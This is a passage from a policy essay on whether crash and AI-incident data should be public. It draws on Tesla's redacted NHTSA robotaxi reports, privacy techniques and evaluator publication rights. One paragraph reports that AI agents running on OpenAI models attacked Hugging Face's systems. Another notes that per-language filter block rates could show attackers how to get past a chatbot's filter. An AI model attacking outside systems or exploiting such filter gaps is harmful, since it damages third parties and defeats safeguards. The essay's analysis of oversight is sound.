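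Companies can request confidentiality under an exemption in the US freedom-of-information law for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company official signs a *Certificate in Support of Request for Confidentiality*, a form in the Code of Federal Regulations, stating that the material is confidential and proprietary. NHTSA then withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so a narrative can stay hidden for months before the agency decides whether it contains a trade secret. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), says that a redaction in the public file shows only that the company has made a claim.

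For most of a year, Tesla claimed confidentiality for every robotaxi narrative, and it was the only robotaxi company to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In May 2026 it dropped the claims and filed new versions of all 17 reports. The table shows what the narratives added to four of the reports.

| Month | What the public knew before | What the narrative added |
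|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hit a fixed object at 8 miles per hour, minor injury | A remote operator had taken over and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence |
| September 2025 | Collision with a cyclist | The car had stopped at a red light, and a passing cycle taxi clipped its mirror |
| September 2025 | Hit an animal at 27 miles per hour | A dog ran into the junction, and the car slowed and steered left before contact |
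| October 2025 | Incident at 18 miles per hour | The car's mirror hit a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street |

In eight of the 17 crashes, another vehicle, cycle or scooter ran into the Tesla. In another eight, the Tesla hit something that wasn't moving, and a remote operator was driving in two of those. The remaining crash involved a dog.

Without the narratives, outsiders could only count crashes. Early in 2026, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one per 55,000 miles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. Tesla's rate was therefore nine times the human rate for police-reported crashes, and between three and four times the rate that includes unreported ones.

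Those ratios might well have been smaller if outsiders could have read the crash narratives. Few people would call the police over a minor crash, such as a cycle taxi clipping their mirror. When Teoh and colleagues removed such crashes from Waymo's record, the count fell from 372 to 64. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could do the same for Tesla, so withholding the narratives probably made its cars look worse than they were.

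Confidentiality also hid the fact that a person was driving remotely in two Tesla Robotaxi crashes. The report form has a field for a remote operator, but Tesla first used it for a later crash, in Houston in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Anyone with only the coded fields would have blamed the software for the two earlier crashes.

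Narratives also help readers catch errors in the rest of a report. In a June 2026 report, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped behind an SUV, which then reversed into it, but the coded field records the Tesla as backing up. At least one of these entries is wrong or misleading, and a reader who could see only the code would have had no reason to doubt it.

Tesla's newer robotaxi narratives are still readable. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026 about a pothole in Dallas. But Tesla made the change voluntarily. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order in its current form, which does not prevent Tesla from claiming confidentiality again.

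Tesla still redacts its reports on driver-assistance systems. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, counts nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and finds 99.9% of the narratives blacked out. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in which a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted.

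### The case for secrecy

Companies worry most about competitors. Electrek reports that Tesla argued that publishing its crash data would harm it financially because rivals could use the data to judge its progress. This is hard to accept for the crash narratives, since Waymo, Zoox and others were publishing theirs and Tesla's turned out to describe mostly minor bumps. The argument is more plausible for software versions, which could show how often a company updates its system and which updates caused problems. For AI developers, the equivalent worry is about usage data broken down by industry or purpose.

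Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026), in *Building Trust Through Transparency*, a report for the Progressive Policy Institute, warn that large unfiltered releases of data could slow innovation across the industry as companies move to protect their trade secrets. They also warn that broad exemptions for proprietary information can hide real safety problems from regulators.

A second concern is that detailed summaries could help attackers. If a table showed that a chatbot's filter stopped 98% of dangerous requests in English but 60% in another language, a criminal would learn which language to use. The overall number of blocked requests would be far less useful to him.

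Developers also have to protect their users. A record that gives the date, the town and a description of someone's mental-health crisis could identify that person to neighbours even without a name. This concern is stronger for chatbots than for cars, since people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else.

Finally, people may report more frankly in private, and the US airlines' data pool is based on that assumption. Protection from penalties could also encourage frankness. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes keeping certain filings confidential and barring regulators from penalising a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. The bar on penalties would work for published figures too, although it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

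### The case for publication

People who want publication mostly want someone other than the regulator to be able to repeat the check. The insurance institute's study of Waymo relied on hundreds of published narratives, so anyone who disagreed with its coding could redo it, as Jang did with a language model. Surgeons couldn't question the FDA's judgement of surgical stapler injuries because they didn't know most of the reports existed.

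Regulators may also lack the time to examine reports closely. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), which NHTSA filed to get its data collection approved, estimates that the agency will receive 9,574 crash reports and updates a year and that three-quarters of them will take 15 minutes each to review. Those reviews would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one analyst's working year. Fifteen minutes is probably enough to decide whether a crash needs investigating, but it leaves little time to match the report to other records.

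Electrek's reporters have been doing some of that matching themselves, comparing the city, month, vehicle, speed and time in a redacted report of a fatal crash with local news until only one crash fits. By mid-October 2026 they had matched nine crashes. In one, police in Texas had suggested that the driver suffered a medical episode, and Tesla's report showed driver assistance engaged at 104 miles per hour. That doesn't show that the system caused the crash, but the public account had left it out.

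One of the nine was a fatal crash in New Jersey that Electrek had seen in the news and flagged as missing from the federal data. It then appeared in the next release. Reporters could check for omissions because the place and date were public, even though Tesla had redacted the narrative. Without the narrative, they couldn't judge what the car had done wrong.

NHTSA can do some checks that outsiders can't. It removes the day from each date in the public file, so nobody outside can tell whether a company met the five-day reporting deadline. Outsiders could still spot much longer delays. By September 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), and a reader of the public file could spot a gap that long.

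An agency may also grow too close to the few companies it oversees, particularly if its staff hope to work for them later. To reduce this risk, ARI proposes rotating government examination teams and limiting job moves between the teams and the developers they examine. Publishing the figures would also help, because an agency is less likely to overlook a bad number that everyone can see.

### Protecting people without hiding the total

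Statisticians have two common ways to publish counts without exposing individuals. Small-cell suppression replaces any count below a threshold, often five or ten, with a label such as "under 10". Differential privacy adds a small random number to each count, which limits how much anyone can infer about whether a particular person is in the data.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,240 users instructions for self-harm in a quarter with 300 million conversations. Three of those users are under 18 and live in the same small town.

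| Group | True count | Small-cell suppression | Differential privacy, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-18s in the town | 3 | "Under 10" | 0 to 6 |
| All users | 1,240 | 1,240 | 1,237 to 1,243 |

Suppressing a town's count is simple, but it can fail. If the developer also publishes a regional total of 212 for under-18s, and the other towns add up to 209, anyone can subtract to find that the hidden count is three. To prevent this, the developer has to hide a second town's count as well.

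Differential privacy gives a more exact guarantee. For every possible published result:

P(result if the person is in the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result if the person isn't)

The same holds with the two cases swapped. The number ε sets how much a result can reveal. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a neighbour's child was in the count could become at most 73% sure either way (2.7/3.7).

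When each person can change a count by at most one, the developer can meet this guarantee by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with a scale of 1/ε. About 95% of the time the noise is smaller than 3/ε, which gives the ranges in the table at ε = 1. The guarantee weakens as the developer publishes more figures. Ten figures that each include the same person at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 10, which raises the factor to about 22,000 and leaves almost no guarantee.

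Noise of three in either direction hides the children in the town's figures well but barely changes the company's incident rate. It shifts the rate of 4.13 incidents per million conversations by about 0.01 at most, while chance alone makes the rate uncertain by about 0.23. An outsider could test a claim about the overall rate just as well with the noisy figure as with the true one.

User privacy is therefore a good reason to withhold detailed tables but not a company's totals. These methods also do not hide a company's size. Even if the noise had to cover a user with 1,000 conversations, it would be about 3,000 in a total of 300 million, so a competitor would still learn how much business the developer has.

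A developer that considers its usage secret could publish a range instead of an exact figure, such as 250 to 500 million conversations. With 1,240 incidents, the rate would be between about 2.5 and 5 per million. That range would rule out a claim of fewer than two per million and support a claim of fewer than six, but outsiders could not determine whether a claim of fewer than four was true.

Reporting small counts as "under 10" and adding noise to them can both hide safety failures when a company's total is small. Four severe failures in 10 million conversations would be strong evidence that a developer had broken a limit of one per 10 million. The label would conceal this, and noise could change the four to a one. The safest course is to apply these methods to the detailed tables and publish exact company-wide counts of severe incidents, since a count of four among millions of users seldom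 identifies anyone.

### Who gets to see what

In US nuclear licensing, a company that wants to keep trade secrets in a technical report confidential marks the sensitive passages and gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a sworn statement explaining why disclosing them would do harm. It usually also files a public version without those passages, so readers can follow the argument and see where something is missing. In Tesla's reports, this kind of redaction might have removed a software version from a narrative but kept the references to the dog, the trailer hitch and the remote operator.

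Paired confidential and public versions help only if someone limits what the company can remove from the public one. According to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about whether its new Cybercab meets federal safety standards, but the public version of its answers contains no information. Teoh and colleagues' proposed ban on blacking out a whole narrative would prevent the most extreme redactions. A deadline for the agency to rule on each confidentiality claim would also help, because delay currently favours the company.

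Fung and colleagues would sort the information by audience instead. A public dashboard for driverless cars, updated every quarter, would show total miles and incidents per million miles for different road types and conditions. Regulators and approved researchers could also use a detailed database that included automated miles, hours of driving and fleet sizes. Companies would report minor events such as hard braking only as monthly or quarterly totals, unless the number of events rose above a threshold.

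This would supply the mileage that the Standing General Order lacks. But Fung and colleagues don't suggest breaking down the dashboard's data by company, and researchers can't test one company's claim with an industry-wide rate. They also don't specify who would approve researchers or whether companies could review papers before publication. If companies could, the researchers would be in much the same position as the evaluators now negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI.

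A trusted intermediary would withhold the detailed records from both the public and the regulator. Goedicke and colleagues want companies that test self-driving cars to share some of their data through such a body, partly to compensate the communities whose roads they use and to give those communities some control. For a chatbot, a researcher might ask how many incidents involved under-18s at night and receive only the number. The intermediary could use secure hardware so that its own staff never saw the conversations. Outsiders could then check a good deal, but they would be limited to the questions the intermediary agreed to answer and the records the developer chose to hand over.

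ARI proposes a more closed arrangement for a different subject, how much developers use AI to do their own AI research. Developers would file confidential figures every quarter, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a person reviews. The government would publish combined figures in periodic reports. Only filings on safety, evaluation and oversight would come with public summaries, because ARI considers them less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public.

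Like California's yearly totals, these combined figures wouldn't show which company has a problem. They might not protect the companies' secrets either, because the blueprint covers only a few developers. If only two file, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's.

ARI's plan makes better provision for repeating a confidential check. At first, government examiners would test whether developers follow their safety frameworks. If enough competent private firms emerged, each developer would eventually have two accredited verifiers for each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between their findings would lead to a review. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The same design would suit incident counts. If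 one verifier found 24 serious incidents in a developer's files and the other found 31, the regulator would know to investigate further.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, likewise want developers to give different information to government, industry and civil society. For example, a security agency might get the details of a new way to misuse a model, while rival developers get an anonymous warning and the public gets a general description. This seems sensible for warnings, but it could leave no recipient with all the data needed to test a claim. If one agency has the incident data and another has the usage data, neither can calculate an incident rate.

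### The dispute over evaluators' reports

Publication rights became an urgent question in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

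Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

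By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that it wasn't accurate to say it was seeking significant control in all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

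Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Reuters reported no final agreement. Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could apparently refuse to approve its report.

The same facts can be both a developer's secrets and evidence about its risks. Suppose an evaluator finds 40 serious incidents in a developer's logs and the developer had reported 24. The developer could call the figure of 40 confidential because it comes from internal records. If the report noted a major redaction, readers would know that something was missing, but not that the safety claim had failed. To prevent this, the developer and evaluator could agree before the work starts on a few results that the developer can't redact, such as whether the evaluator could reproduce the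 reported count and by how much it was wrong.

A recent investigation shows that the right to publish isn't enough by itself. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofits had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

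OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report and suggested changes. METR and Redwood said they had altered the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing and that they stood by their findings. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. Evaluators who need an invitation will probably always feel some of this pressure, whatever their contract allows.

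More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A legal right of access, such as auditors would have under the FRONTIER Act, would do more than a promise of editorial freedom, because a company couldn't respond to a critical report by denying the next auditor access.

### Who could repeat the check

| Arrangement | Who else could repeat the regulator's check | Main limit |
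|---|---|---|
| Coded fields public, narratives redacted | Anyone, for missing events | Nobody outside can judge what happened, or work out a rate without exposure |
| Paired versions | Anyone, as far as the public version goes | The company may remove too much |
| Public dashboard and research database | Anyone for the published rates, approved researchers for the coding | Needs figures for each company and freedom to publish |
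| Trusted intermediary | Anyone whose questions it accepts | Depends on the records it receives |
| Confidential filings with two verifiers | The second verifier | The public sees only the outcome, if that |
| Different information for each recipient | Recipients with both incidents and exposure | There may be none |
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators | The company may control access or publication |

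The dashboard and research database look best for checking claims about how often a system causes harm, provided that the public part names each company and gives its incident count, its exposure (exact or as a range) and its definitions. Anyone could then divide incidents by exposure, and researchers could publish disagreements about which incidents belonged in the count. The two verifiers are better suited to claims that require reading private conversations or internal logs. A regulator could use both arrangements, since a public rate would give the verifiers a specific number to reproduce.

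Events missing from the data remain the hardest problem under any of these arrangements. Electrek could check for missing Tesla crashes because anyone can look up a road death by date and town. Publishing the date and town of a chatbot user's suicide attempt would be cruel, so approved researchers would have to do that kind of matching inside the restricted database, comparing a developer's incidents with hospital records or complaints.
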